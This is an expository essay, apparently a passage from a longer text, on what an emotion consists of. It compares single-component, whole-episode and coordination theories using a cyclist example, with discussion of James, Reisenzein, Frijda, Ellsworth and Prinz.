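# What an emotion is made of: one component, the whole episode, or the coordination among components

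## What are the components of an emotion?

Emotions are states such as fear, anger, sadness and joy. They usually arise when something happens that matters to a person, and several things in that person change together. Someone who is afraid sees something as dangerous, wants to get away from it, has a faster heartbeat, flinches or runs, and feels a certain way. Psychologists and philosophers call these changes the components of an emotion. Most of them use roughly the same list of components but disagree about which ones the word "emotion" refers to.

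Theorists have listed the components of emotion since at least 1880. Sander, in *Feelings, and the Multicomponential Approach to Emotions*, cites the philosopher James McCosh, who that year named four elements: a motive, an idea of something that would satisfy or disappoint it, a conscious feeling, and a bodily disturbance. A century later, Kleinginna and Kleinginna sorted the definitions they could find into 11 categories. The largest held 32 twentieth-century definitions that describe emotion as having several components. Theorists have disagreed for just as long about what an emotion is. In *Introduction to Volume I*, from a recent guide to emotion theory by 101 specialists, Scarantino finds strong consensus on the elements of emotions but no shared understanding of what emotions are. Scarantino compares the elements to ingredients that can go into a recipe, with different theorists writing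 different recipes.

### A cyclist and a car door

Suppose a woman is cycling past parked cars when a driver opens a door just ahead of her. She swerves around it and stays upright. This takes a second or two and involves all five of the usual components of an emotion.

She registers the door as a threat. This is the cognitive component, and its function is evaluation. Psychologists call this evaluation an appraisal. It weighs an event against a person's goals, expectations and ability to cope, and it need not be conscious or deliberate. We can describe her appraisal simply as "danger", or break it down as Moors does with appraisals of this kind in *Demystifying Emotions* (2022): the event bears on a goal, works against it, and is hard to control.

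People can react differently to the same event. *The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) reports a survey in which more than 3,000 working adults in different countries said how they would react to overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them. About 43 per cent chose anger, 38 per cent sadness, 24 per cent contempt and 14 per cent good humour (many chose more than one). Theorists who give appraisal a central place attribute such differences to how each person interprets the event.

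Along with the appraisal, the cyclist has an urge to get out of the door's path. This is the motivational component, usually called an action tendency, which is a readiness to act in a certain way whether or not the act follows. If a lorry were beside her, she might have the same urge but keep going straight. Action tendencies can be more or less specific. The tendency to turn the handlebars, for example, is a concrete one that serves the more abstract tendency to avoid the door.

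Meanwhile her heart speeds up, her blood pressure rises and adrenaline enters her blood. These changes make up the somatic component. Like the motivational component, it prepares and supports action. An urge to swerve does little to help her unless her muscles are ready to act on it.

The motor component covers overt behaviour, and its function is action. It includes large movements such as the swerve and small ones such as a gasp or a widening of the eyes.

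The last component is feeling, the conscious experience. The cyclist may feel a jolt of alarm, her heart pounding, and the pull to one side. She may also recognise the experience as fear. Moors separates this second-order experience, the experience of having a particular emotion, from the raw feeling. The function of feeling is to monitor the other components, which may help her to regulate them, say by slowing down and taking a breath.

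In Scherer and Moors's model, appraisal comes first and changes action tendencies, physiology and expression. The brain integrates these into a feeling, which the person may then name. Most of the arrows in their diagram point in both directions, because the effect of one component on another can feed back and start another round of changes. Once past the door, for example, the cyclist might look over her shoulder and see that the driver was staring at a phone. Her appraisal shifts from danger to blame, her urge to get away becomes an urge to shout, and her heart keeps beating fast instead of slowing down.

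Not every theorist accepts that order, or any fixed order. Moors (2009) points out in *Theories of emotion causation* that although a cause has to come before its effect, an earlier part of a sequence need not cause a later part. If the cyclist's heart speeds up before she finishes turning the handlebars, it does not follow that her heart made her turn them.

### Function and bodily form

Each component described so far has a function and some bodily activity that carries it out, and theorists can define the component by either. Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, lists both, and the functions he lists differ somewhat from those in Moors' review.

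| Component | Function in Moors | Function in Scherer | Bodily system in Scherer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Evaluation of the stimulus | Evaluation of objects and events | Central nervous system |
| Motivational | Preparation and support of action | Preparation and direction of action | Central nervous system |
| Somatic | Preparation and support of action | Regulation of the system | Central, hormonal and autonomic nervous systems |
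| Motor | Action | Communication of reactions and intentions | Somatic nervous system, which moves the muscles |
| Feeling | Monitoring, which may serve regulation | Monitoring of the internal state and of dealings with the environment | Central nervous system |

The best example for the motor row depends on which function we assign to it. The swerve is the obvious example if the function is action, but the gasp fits better if the function is communication. Scherer's examples for that row fit communication too, since they are facial and vocal expressions.

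The racing heart is part of the somatic component, which can be defined by its bodily form or by its function. The bodily definition is a set of changes in particular organs, nerves and glands. The functional definition is whatever gets the organism ready to act and keeps it supplied while it does. Both definitions pick out the same events in the cyclist. But a creature that had no heart and some other way of getting energy to its limbs would lack the component on the bodily definition and could have it on the functional one.

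Distinguishing components by function and distinguishing them by bodily form both have problems. Moors objects that requiring every component to have a function may be too restrictive, since some theorists regard feelings as by-products with no function. Sorting by bodily form is difficult because appraisals, urges and feelings presumably take place in the brain, which is part of the body. A theorist who counts brain activity as somatic risks counting the same event twice, so many restrict the somatic component to what happens outside the brain.

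Definitions of individual components also cause disputes. Whether emotions have a cognitive component depends partly on what "cognitive" means. The cyclist's split-second reading of the door counts as cognitive if the word covers any processing of information about the event, but not if it covers only deliberate thought. A theorist who uses the narrower meaning might leave cognition off the list. The number of components also varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emotion* (2018) distinguishes six, rather than five, in the fear of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. It separates expression from behaviour, places the tendency to flee under behaviour, and adds a "mental" component for the way attention narrows onto the bear.

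### The episode and the emotion proper

Theorists can agree on everything that happened to the cyclist and still disagree about which part of it was her fear. The emotional episode is everything from the triggering event through the later components and immediate consequences. Here it includes the door, the appraisal, the urge, the heartbeat, the swerve, the feeling, and perhaps the shaky legs at the next traffic light. The emotion proper is the part of the episode that counts as the emotion under a given theory.

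William James, whose writings of the 1880s and 1890s started much of the modern debate, identified the emotion with the feeling. The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda, writing in 1986, identified it with the state of readiness to act. Other theorists, Scherer among them, include all or most of the components. A component that a theorist leaves out of the emotion itself still belongs to the episode, usually as a cause or consequence of the emotion. Some theorists, for example, regard all behaviour as a consequence of emotion. Others, as Moors notes, divide it, so that the cyclist's spontaneous swerve would be part of her fear, while a planned act, such as turning back to photograph the number plate, would only result from it.

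A theory can focus on one component of emotion without identifying the emotion with it. A psychologist who mainly studies facial expressions, for example, need not think that the cyclist's fear was her widened eyes. Dukes and Sander (2024), in *Affectivism and the Emotional Elephant*, match five major families of theory with five components. Appraisal theories centre on cognition, basic emotion theory on expression, constructionist theories on feeling, motivational theories on action tendencies, and bodily theories on autonomic nervous system activity. But they add that each family also acknowledges the other components.

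Theorists agree more about what an emotional episode contains than about what the emotion itself is, so the psychologist James Russell proposed in 2003 to talk of emotional episodes instead of emotions. This gives researchers a common object to study, but it does not settle the older question of what "fear" refers to.

### Parts and causes

A constitutive explanation describes what a thing consists of, while a causal explanation describes what brought it about. Moors illustrates the difference with a hangover, which consists of a headache, nausea and a dry mouth. Heavy drinking the night before causes the hangover but isn't part of it.

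The line is much harder to draw for emotions, and theorists most often disagree about where to place appraisal. On a causal theory, the cyclist's appraisal of the door as a threat causes her fear, which is something separate, such as a feeling or an urge to get away. On a constitutive theory, the appraisal is her fear, or part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the constitutive approach as dominant in philosophy and the causal one as having significant support in psychology.

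The two camps can agree about everything that happened in the street and still disagree about what counts as fear. Suppose the cyclist had appraised the door as a threat but nothing else had followed: no urge, no change in her heartbeat, no feeling. A theorist who holds that the appraisal causes fear would conclude that she was not afraid, because the usual cause had occurred without its effect. A theorist who identifies fear with the appraisal would conclude that she was afraid. For a theorist who regards the appraisal as one part among several, the answer depends on how many of the parts fear can occur without.

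The psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth, whom Moors cites, argued that appraisal is no more the cause of an emotion than eggs are the cause of a cake. The comparison is useful but can mislead, because a part of something can also act on its other parts. In Scherer's theory, as Sander explains, appraisal is one of the five components and also determines the changes in the other four. Whether appraisal is a cause therefore depends on which effect is meant. The cyclist's appraisal can be part of her fear and also cause her racing heart, but on that theory it can hardly cause the fear as a whole, since the fear already includes it.

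### Why a list of ingredients is not a definition

Even if theorists agreed on exactly which components belong to an emotion, they would still not have a definition. A definition has to include everything it is meant to cover and exclude everything else. The classic way to do this is to give conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, as being a man and being unmarried are for "bachelor". A list of components may not be sufficient. A hangover can consist of a headache, nausea and a dry mouth, for example, but someone with flu may have all three. Moors suggests that to tell the two apart, one probably has to bring in the cause.

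Moors reviews several states that theorists have excluded from the emotions because they lack a necessary component. Theorists exclude the startle reflex because it bypasses evaluation, and feeling cold because it is not about anything in the way that the cyclist's fear is about the door. They exclude attitudes and preferences because these lack clear bodily and behavioural changes.

But a state can have every component and still not seem to be an emotion. In Frijda's example, a piece of soap slips through someone's fingers in the shower. What the person is inclined to do changes, they have a feeling and a bodily response, and they grope for the soap. Few people would call this an emotional episode, yet hardly anyone would hesitate to call the cyclist afraid, and the same kinds of change occur in her. Theorists have proposed different conditions to explain the difference. Some require that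 the event matter to an important goal, such as staying uninjured, rather than a minor one like holding on to the soap. Others require that the feeling be pleasant or unpleasant, and still others look at how the components change together.

A theorist can also define emotion by typical features instead of necessary ones. Moors compares this to the way we recognise lemons, most of which are oval, yellow and sour, although some are round and some are green. This makes borderline cases easier to accept, but the theorist still has to decide which features to list and how many of them an episode needs to count as an emotion.

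### Three answers

Theorists have given three main answers to the question of what the emotion proper is:

- An emotion is one of the components, such as the feeling or the action tendency, and the rest of the episode is its causes and consequences.
- An emotion is the whole episode, or at any rate all or most of its components taken together.
- An emotion is the coordination among the components, that is, their changing together because they influence one another or because the same process drives them.

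Some theorists, most prominently Scherer, combine the whole-episode answer with the coordination answer. Scherer's definition requires synchronized changes in all or most of the five components.

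## Can an emotion be just one component?

In everyday talk, "she was afraid" and "she felt afraid" mean nearly the same thing, so a theorist who wants to identify emotion with a single component will probably think of feeling first. Other theorists have picked the judgment that something bad is happening, or the readiness to do something about it. Whichever component they pick, they have to explain cases where the component occurs without an emotion, and cases where what looks like an emotion occurs without the component.

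### James's subtraction argument

In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), James argued that fear is our feeling of bodily changes as they happen. Seeing a bear sets off these changes directly, and they cause the fear, whereas we ordinarily assume that we are frightened first and then run. On this view, when the cyclist sees the door, her heart jumps and her muscles tense, and her fear is her experience of those changes. James confined the claim to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, such as fear, rage and grief, and set aside quieter states like the pleasure of solving a problem.

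James's central argument is a thought experiment in which we imagine a strong emotion and then remove from consciousness every feeling of its bodily symptoms. He could not imagine what fear would be left without the feelings of a quickened heartbeat, shallow breathing, trembling lips, weak limbs and gooseflesh. Rage would be reduced to a dispassionate judgment that somebody deserves punishment, and grief to the bare recognition that things have gone badly. He concluded that these emotions are made of bodily feelings.

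The view explains well how being afraid differs from merely noting a danger. It also explains fear that has no object. James had a friend who suffered attacks of dread, which seemed to stop as soon as he managed to breathe deeply and stand up straight.

James's subtraction argument proves less than he wanted, though. If no fear survives the loss of the bodily feelings, then those feelings are necessary for fear, but fear might still consist of them and the perception of danger together. James also removed more than bodily sensations. His list for rage includes the "impulse to vigorous action", which is an urge, so a theorist who identifies anger with the urge could accept his result.

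Not everyone gets James's result. He admitted that some people insisted they didn't, and he suspected that many of them had misunderstood the question. In *Emotions and the body*, Díaz asked 189 people online. Each described a dangerous, sad or offensive situation, imagined being in it, and rated whether they would be afraid, sad or angry, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). They then imagined it again without the bodily feelings, which Díaz described in James's own words. The average rating fell from 3.76 to 3.09, so people became less sure they would have the emotion, but most thought they still would. A second study found the same for emotions that people were actually having.

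This is a problem for James's appeal to what most people find when they introspect, but weaker evidence about emotion itself. Someone who says they would still consider themselves afraid may be thinking of the danger or of wanting to get away, rather than of any feeling that remains.

A real patient would be better evidence than an imagined one. James said that someone who had no bodily sensation but still had strong emotional feelings would refute him. In a postscript he discussed a near match, a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who had lost all sensation, inside and out, except in one eye and one ear. His doctor, Strümpell, reported that the boy showed shame when he soiled his bed, grief that he could no longer taste a favourite dish, anger at the hospital attendants and fear of punishment. James replied that Strümpell had seen only the outward signs and had never asked the boy what he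 felt. That is fair, but it commits James to saying that someone could do everything an angry person does, including quarrel with the attendants, without being angry. Later patients have not settled the matter either, because people with spinal cord injuries lose some feedback from the body, as Díaz notes, but never all of it.

James's view also requires the body to respond differently in different emotions, since otherwise all emotions would feel the same. In *More on James and the Physical Basis of Emotion*, Reisenzein and Stephan (2014) think the physiological differences are too small to explain why emotions feel different, and that the claim that emotions are bodily feelings is very likely false.

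A theorist can exclude the body from an emotion and still include the feeling. Emotional experience may also contain more than bodily sensation. Sander cites Frijda's 2005 view that this experience generally reflects appraisal and action readiness as well as arousal and pleasantness. Some of Scherer's colleagues regard feeling as a product of synchronization among the other components.

### Reisenzein's version

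The psychologist Rainer Reisenzein has worked out the most detailed feeling theory of this kind. *What is an Emotion in the Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion?* (Reisenzein, 2012) treats emotions as feelings caused by beliefs and desires, which are not themselves parts of the emotion. In this theory, the feelings arise in the mind or brain and don't depend on signals from the heart or gut.

His example is a woman called Mary who follows an election. If she wants a candidate to win and comes to believe that he has won, she is happy. If she wants him to win and isn't sure, she hopes. If she wants him to lose and isn't sure, she is afraid. If she wants him to lose, believed he would win, and then learns that he lost, she is relieved. Surprise requires only a new belief that contradicts an old one, not a desire.

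Reisenzein suggests that two built-in mechanisms do this unconsciously. One compares each new belief with existing desires, and the other compares it with existing beliefs. When either detects a match or a mismatch, it sends a signal, which we usually experience as pleasure, displeasure, surprise, hope, fear or some mixture. The cyclist wants to avoid being hit and now believes that the door may hit her, so she has an unpleasant feeling. The signal then helps to shift her attention, speed up her heart and move her arms. So the racing heart comes after the fear, whereas James put it before. Reisenzein thinks the signal should be called the "emotion" partly because beliefs and desires cause it and it in turn contributes to everything else.

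Reisenzein argues that Mary's happiness can't simply be her wanting the candidate to win and believing that he has. His first reason is that this leaves out the pleasure she feels. The belief that someone has won an election isn't pleasant or unpleasant in itself. Desires sometimes are, but their feeling is often the opposite of the emotion's, as when satisfying an unpleasant craving feels good.

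His second objection concerns intensity. A traveller who may miss a connecting flight is more afraid the more likely that seems and the more she wants to catch it. Her belief and her desire each have a strength, but her fear has only one intensity, so something has to combine the two strengths. On Reisenzein's account the feeling does this, because its intensity depends on both.

These arguments show at most that a feeling belongs to the emotion. Two other psychologists, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Maria Miceli, accept that much and hold that belief, desire and feeling merge into a single whole, which is the emotion. One of Reisenzein's two main objections to including the desire is about timing. Once Mary learns that her candidate has won, she no longer wants him to win, because he already has. Reisenzein guesses that the mind needs perhaps 300 milliseconds to notice this and delete the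 desire, but her joy lasts longer. If the desire were part of her joy, the joy should end when the desire does. This objection depends on his guess, and he concedes that nobody has firm data on how fast desires disappear.

The other objection seems stronger to me than it may at first look, so it needs spelling out.

 

Oscar is sad that he was not invited to a party. He believes that he wasn't invited, and he wanted to be. If his sadness contained both the belief and the desire, it would be about not being invited and also about being invited. But he is sad only about not being invited.

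One difficulty for the theory is that it implies a feeling of this kind is not in itself about anything, although Mary's happiness certainly seems to be about the election. Reisenzein calls this appearance an illusion. He argues that the mechanism that produces the pleasure also directs her attention to the news, so the pleasure and the news seem to belong together. He also allows that happiness and pride might feel exactly alike and differ only in their causes, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that pride has its own distinct feel.

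### Can an emotion go unfelt?

If an emotion is a conscious feeling, there can be no unfelt emotions. Ordinary speech seems to allow them. A man may snap at people all morning and realise he is angry only when a colleague points it out. But perhaps he felt the anger all along and paid no attention to it, so psychologists have looked for clearer cases of unfelt emotion.

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, asked 39 students how thirsty they were, then had them say whether faces on a screen were male or female. Another face appeared for 16 milliseconds just before each visible face. The first eight of these hidden faces were neutral, to provide a baseline. The next eight were all happy, all neutral or all angry, depending on the student. After each set of eight, the students rated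 their mood and arousal and poured themselves a lemon-lime drink, some in that order and some in the reverse. In a later test, they picked out the hidden faces correctly 51.6 per cent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

The hidden faces changed how much thirsty students drank. These are the researchers' estimates for students well above average in thirst (one standard deviation above the mean), after the second set of faces:

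| | Angry faces | Neutral faces | Happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Mood (−5 to 5) | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| Arousal (−5 to 5) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The differences in mood and arousal were not statistically significant, and mood ratings were, contrary to expectation, slightly lower with happy faces. The faces had no reliable effect on drinking among students who weren't thirsty.

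A second study, with 29 students, used a 20-item mood questionnaire and a single sip of the drink. Thirsty students who rated the drink right after the faces were willing to pay 38 cents for a can when the faces were happy and 10 cents when the faces were angry. Again the researchers found no reliable change in mood.

The samples were small and the effects were fragile. In both studies, a later round with the opposite expression had no significant effect. In the second study, the effect on price disappeared among students who filled in the mood questionnaire first, so the students whose prices shifted had rated their mood only after the drink, when a brief feeling might have faded. But the students who rated their mood immediately also reported no change. Winkielman and colleagues concede that a negative result is never conclusive, but they argue that people should notice a conscious reaction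 strong enough to more than double what they pour.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the label "unconscious affect". According to *Affective realism*, on the website of her book *How Emotions Are Made*, people feel the affect and are unaware only of where it comes from and what it does. This fits many everyday cases, such as blaming a bad mood on the wrong person. It fits the drinking studies less easily, because the students had the chance to report a change in how they felt, even if they didn't know its source, and they reported none. If Barrett is right, the change must have been too slight or too brief for the scales to detect.

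Even if the reactions were unfelt, they may not have been emotions. Winkielman and Berridge (2004), in *Unconscious emotion*, argue that emotion can be unconscious, but the evidence concerns positive and negative reactions in general. In the 2005 paper, Winkielman and colleagues say more cautiously that hidden faces showing fear, anger, disgust or sadness might have to produce different states, each with its own bodily pattern and action tendency, for the reactions to deserve the name "unconscious emotion". Nothing in the drinking studies suggests that a student who poured less was unconsciously angry or afraid. The faces made a drink more or less attractive, which is very different from what happened to the cyclist.

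So James's view is consistent with these experiments, because he can say that the students had an unfelt reaction and no emotion. Reisenzein, strictly speaking, identifies the emotion with the signal, which can stay unconscious when it is too weak, and treats the conscious feeling as the usual result. This allows for unfelt emotion by giving up the idea that an emotion has to be felt. Díaz notes that some theorists in James's tradition make a similar move by identifying the emotion with the bodily changes and only the *experience* of emotion with feeling them.

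### Emotions as judgments

The philosophers Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum identify emotions with judgments of value. On this view, the cyclist's fear is her judgment that something bad is about to happen to her, and the pounding heart, the urge to swerve and the jolt of alarm usually accompany or follow it. Nussbaum, quoted by Díaz, says of grief that if her blood pressure turned out to have been low throughout and her pulse had never gone above sixty, we would have no reason to conclude that she was not really grieving.

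The view that emotions are judgments best explains the features that Reisenzein's view explains worst. Judgments are about things, which explains how fear can be about the door or grief about a death. They also differ in content as finely as emotions do, so the view can easily separate pride from happiness. And judgments can be mistaken, which explains why we tell people that their anger is unjustified but don't say that of a headache.

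One objection to treating an emotion as just a judgment is that people can make the judgment without feeling the emotion. James imagined someone who sees a bear and judges it best to run but isn't afraid. His more realistic example is an expert art critic who sees exactly what is good in a picture but whose highest praise is "Not so very bad". An amateur who understands much less may be far more moved. If the critic's judgment is at least as favourable as the amateur's, the emotion must be more than the judgment.

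An emotion can also seem to occur without the matching judgment. James observed that we shrink back when a friend walks near the edge of a precipice, even though we know he is safe. A judgment theorist could say that we hold two judgments at once, that he is safe and that he is in danger. But then an ordinary shudder would involve contradictory judgments, and it is hard to see what evidence there is for the second one apart from the shudder.

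Reisenzein (2009) doubts that emotions need judgments of value even as causes. If the cyclist wants to stay uninjured and believes that a door is opening in front of her, that is enough to make her afraid. She doesn't also have to judge that the door is bad.

### Emotions as readiness to act

If an emotion is a state of action readiness, as Frijda held, the cyclist's fear is her readiness to get away from the door. Her appraisal causes that readiness, her racing heart supports it, and she swerves unless something stops her.

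Frijda's theory explains why emotions matter so much for behaviour without tying each one to a fixed movement. A frightened person may run, hide or keep perfectly still, and all of these can serve the same tendency to avoid harm. James's theory has difficulty explaining how emotions influence behaviour. As Reisenzein and Stephan read him, it implies that people don't flee *because* they are afraid, since fear is only the feeling of bodily changes already under way. They think the theory can be revised to avoid this problem, which Frijda's theory doesn't have.

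Urges without emotion are easy to find, however. The thirsty students wanted a drink, someone with an itch wants to scratch, and Frijda himself gives the example of the slipping soap. Some emotions also have no obvious urge. It isn't clear what a person is ready to do when grieving for someone who died years ago, or when quietly glad about a friend's good news. A defender can count listlessness as a change in readiness, because the person is less inclined to do anything. That may work for grief, but tiredness also makes people less inclined to act.

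Frijda counted only some states of readiness as emotions. Moors lists him among the theorists who hold that an emotion occurs when someone appraises an event as relevant to a central goal. The psychologist Magda Arnold had already combined readiness with appraisal in 1960, and added feeling, by defining emotions as felt action tendencies that appraisals cause. Both definitions exclude the itch, but they do so by mentioning a component other than readiness.

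### Which feelings, judgments and urges count?

Every single-component theory has to distinguish emotions from other states that include the same component, because no component occurs only in emotions. Someone who has just run up three flights of stairs feels their heart pounding, and James's theory must explain why that isn't fear. Reisenzein has to distinguish joy from the pleasure of a warm bath. A judgment theorist has to distinguish fear from the calm opinion that a distant country's currency is in danger, perhaps by requiring that the matter be important to the person judging.

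These theorists may have to mention other components when they define an emotion, but that doesn't make those components part of it. Reisenzein explains why with the definition of sunburn. An inflammation of the skin is sunburn only if too much sunlight caused it, yet the sun isn't part of the burn. In the same way, happiness can be the pleasure that a certain belief and desire cause, without containing either of them.

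Suppose a drug gave the cyclist exactly the jolt of alarm that the door gave her, while she sat at home with nothing to worry about. Oddly, on the sunburn model her feeling would not be fear, just as an identical burn from a lamp would not be sunburn. James would have called it fear, since he accepted that drugs and illness could produce emotions by acting on the body. The two theorists agree that emotions are feelings, and we have assumed that the feeling is the same in both cases, so they can't settle their disagreement by examining it more closely. They have to decide how much the rest of the episode matters.

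## Is an emotion the whole episode?

A theorist can count all the components as the emotion instead of choosing one. The cyclist's fear would then include everything from her reading of the door as a threat to her jolt of alarm. This avoids the objection that the theory leaves out the feeling or the urge. But its defenders have to explain whether all five components must be present every time, and why they should count as a single emotion.

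### Eggs in cakes and omelets

Ellsworth's remark that appraisal no more causes an emotion than eggs cause a cake concerns the start of the episode. Appraisal comes early, but it is part of the emotion, as eggs are part of the cake. In 2004 the psychologists Gerald Clore and David Centerbar made a similar comparison about the end of the episode, where people usually think of a scowl as a result of anger. They argued, as Moors reports, that emotion doesn't cause expression, just as eggs don't cause an omelet. The comparison is easiest to follow if the scowl takes the place of the eggs. The scowl is then part of anger, so anger as a whole can't produce it.

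Most people would say that the cyclist swerved because she was afraid. But if the swerve is part of her fear, this explains the swerve partly by itself. A defender of the ingredient view can explain it better by saying that an earlier part of her fear, such as the urge to avoid the door, made her turn the handlebars.

Including behaviour is the most disputed step. Reisenzein (2007), in *What is a definition of emotion?*, objects that everyday words like "anger" refer to states of mind, a point Scherer accepts. Defining anger as a process that includes bodily changes and expressions would then define something else, and Reisenzein sees no need for such a conceptual revolution. In everyday speech, we say that someone was furious and hid it perfectly. This example refutes the view that anger always includes a scowl, but it is less of a problem for the view that a scowl is part of the anger when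 one occurs.

The cooking comparisons are limited, though, because nobody chooses and mixes the components of an emotion as a cook does the ingredients of a cake. If the components belong together, it must be because of how they affect one another or because something in the person drives them all.

### Can an ingredient also be a cause?

Frijda pointed out that being an essential ingredient is not the same as being a cause. Ellsworth (2013), in *Appraisal Theory*, agrees but adds that something can be both. For example, water can cause a seed to become a plant and is also an essential component of the plant. Ellsworth writes that her work has been unclear on whether appraisals cause emotions because her thoughts on it are unclear.

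The water that starts a seed growing is outside the seed at first and becomes part of the plant later, whereas the cyclist's appraisal is supposed to be part of her fear from the beginning. A row of dominoes is a closer match, because the fall of the first one is part of the collapse and also causes the rest of it. Moors notes that theorists who equate the emotion with the whole episode can similarly divide the episode into an antecedent part and a consequent part. They can then ask what produces the consequent part, which is much the same as other theorists asking what produces the emotion.

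The domino model requires the appraisal to come first, if only by a fraction of a second. Ellsworth thinks emotional experiences usually do start with an appraisal, typically that something is new, but she doubts that the appraisal happens alone, before the other changes. When a person notices something new, their heart may slow, their eyes may widen, they stop what they were doing and their experience changes. In her view these changes accompany the appraisal, so a change in appraisal is already an emotional change. Further appraisals follow, some in response to changes in the other components. Since every component influences the others, she says the question of cause doesn't make sense to her.

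That conclusion seems too strong. When components feed back on one another, we may be unable to name one as *the* cause, but we can still ask whether a particular appraisal made someone's heart beat faster a moment later. Ellsworth herself makes a causal claim when she describes components as influencing one another.

An appraisal might also be part of an emotion without causing any of it. Ellsworth (1994), in *Levels of Thought and Levels of Emotion*, raises this possibility for instrumental music. A string quartet doesn't threaten anyone's goals, and nobody is to blame for it. Yet in what she calls casual research in her laboratory, people fairly consistently classed their responses to pieces of music as sad, fearful, triumphant or happy, and somewhat less consistently as angry. She suggests that tempo, rhythm and changes in loudness mimic the bodily and felt side of an emotion. They may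 evoke that side first and then the rest, including a sense of loss, uncertainty or power that isn't about anything in particular. The appraisal would then be one of the music's later effects.

Ellsworth presents this hypothesis as an attempt to deal with a problem for appraisal theories. It also raises a new question, because she thinks the usual action tendencies don't appear when music moves us. If she is right, the listener's sadness has at most four of the five components.

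### How many components are enough?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz uses the name "the Problem of Parts" for the question of which parts of an emotional episode are essential to the emotion. In *Gut Reactions* (2004), he describes someone who has just won a coveted prize. The winner realises what has happened, grins, flushes, wants to leap in the air, remembers past successes and feels a pleasant tingle. Which of these could we take away and still have elation? Ordinary opinion favours the feeling. Prinz cites a study in which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp asked people from different walks of life to rank the components of emotion by importance. Every group put feelings first except a group of philosophy students, who put thoughts first.

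According to Moors, theorists who include all five components rarely require all five on every occasion. Frijda required the urge and the feeling, while Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher required cognition and motivation. Clore and Andrew Ortony proposed in 2013 that any two components are enough if they occur together. Scherer has suggested something similar.

Counting the combinations of components that qualify as an emotion under each rule shows how broad the rule is. If each of the five components is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations with at least one present.

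| What the rule requires | Combinations admitted, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| All five components | 1 |
| At least four | 6 |
| Two named components, such as urge and feeling | 8 |
| At least three | 16 |
| One named component, such as feeling | 16 |
| At least two | 26 |

The figure for "at least three" is the sum of ten combinations of three components, five of four and one of five. "At least two" adds the ten pairs, so Clore and Ortony's rule excludes only the five cases in which a component occurs alone. These figures measure how permissive the rules are in principle, not how often each combination occurs, and some combinations may never occur.

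"Present" also needs defining. A living person always has a heartbeat and a posture, and anyone awake is having some experience, so a component must have changed noticeably to count as present. Each rule therefore contains an unstated threshold for every component, in addition to the number it mentions.

Requiring all five components is too strict. It would exclude the listener's sadness and the anger of someone who keeps a straight face through an insulting meeting. It would also exclude much of what we call surprise, because surprised people often don't look surprised, as Reisenzein points out.

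A rule that requires only two components would wrongly count an itch as an emotion, since an itch combines an unpleasant feeling with an urge to scratch. Raising the number doesn't help much. A jogger has four components, namely a fast heartbeat, moving legs, a readiness to keep going and a feeling of exertion. The angry person in the meeting also has four, which are the appraisal, the urge to answer back, the bodily changes and the feeling. Any rule that only counts components must treat these two cases alike, even though only the anger is an emotion. The difference is in which components are present, because the angry person has judged that something bad has happened and the jogger need not have judged anything.

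A theorist could respond by giving some components more weight than others. This leads to a cluster definition, which lists features that typically go together but doesn't require any single one. A rule like "at least three" is a simple cluster definition that weights every feature equally. Prinz mentions an early example from the philosopher George Pitcher, who held in 1965 that emotions can contain beliefs, dispositions to behave and feelings, none of which is necessary.

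Under a cluster definition, emotions may have little in common. The any-two rule would count both an appraisal with an urge and a bodily change with a feeling as emotions, although the two episodes might share no component. Requiring three of the five components guarantees that any two episodes share at least one, but no single component has to be present in every emotion. Some philosophers, including Jon Elster and Paul Griffiths, suspect that emotions are not a natural kind, meaning a group whose members belong together in nature and not just in our habits of classification.

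How to choose the number depends on what kind of claim a definition of emotion is. Scherer thinks a definition can't be proven and that researchers have to agree it is useful. If he is right, a rule of two can be inconvenient but not false. Reisenzein thinks a proper definition is a hypothesis about what examples such as joy, fear and anger have in common, although researchers can make do with a list of those examples for everyday purposes. On his view, a rule of three looks arbitrary without evidence that three makes a difference, for instance that the remaining components usually change too once three have changed.

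### The slipping soap

Frijda's example of soap slipping through a bather's fingers is a problem for even the strictest rule. Every component has changed, and the changes even seem to be connected in the right way, since the bather gropes for the soap because he or she notices that it has slipped.

The bather has everything on the list, so no counting rule can exclude this case. A theorist who wants to exclude it needs another condition.

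Many appraisal theorists reply that the bather's goal is too minor. To test this, suppose that a wedding ring slips instead and slides towards the drain. The bather registers the slip, changes what they are ready to do, and tenses and gropes much as before, but now we would readily say that they are alarmed. The main difference is the importance of the object, so the reply seems at least partly right.

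People who get upset over trifles are a problem for the condition that an emotion must involve a central goal. A man who flies into a rage at a jar he can't open is angry, though opening jars isn't one of his central goals. Perhaps the jar stood for something more important to him, such as being competent, or perhaps opening it became very important for thirty seconds. Either may be true, but if our only evidence that a goal was central is that he lost his temper, the condition can never fail, and it no longer helps us tell emotions apart from other states.

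Some emotions may also not depend on current goals. Moors notes that Frijda and Scherer allow for this, and that Scherer's examples are disgust and the emotions that music arouses. Requiring the feeling to be pleasant or unpleasant would include these emotions, but it would also include a bather's slight annoyance and exclude surprise and interest when they are neutral.

Another option is to accept that the bather has an emotion, or the beginnings of one. Ellsworth would readily accept this. She describes how a person notices something new, finds it easily explained and unimportant, and moves on, so that the emotion stops before it has developed. The soap example fits that description well. She thinks that whether we call such a moment the start of an emotion or a state just before it is an arbitrary choice of words that no experiment could decide.

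A theorist who starts by treating the five components as equal ingredients, but then accepts the minor-goal reply, ends up relying mainly on appraisal. Relevance to a central goal is part of what the person appraises. That relevance distinguishes the soap from the ring, and the other components help only insofar as they reflect it.

### What makes the parts one thing?

Even if we settle which components an emotion needs, we still have to explain why they form one thing, when the cyclist's fast heartbeat and the colour of her gloves do not. Prinz calls this the Problem of Plenty.

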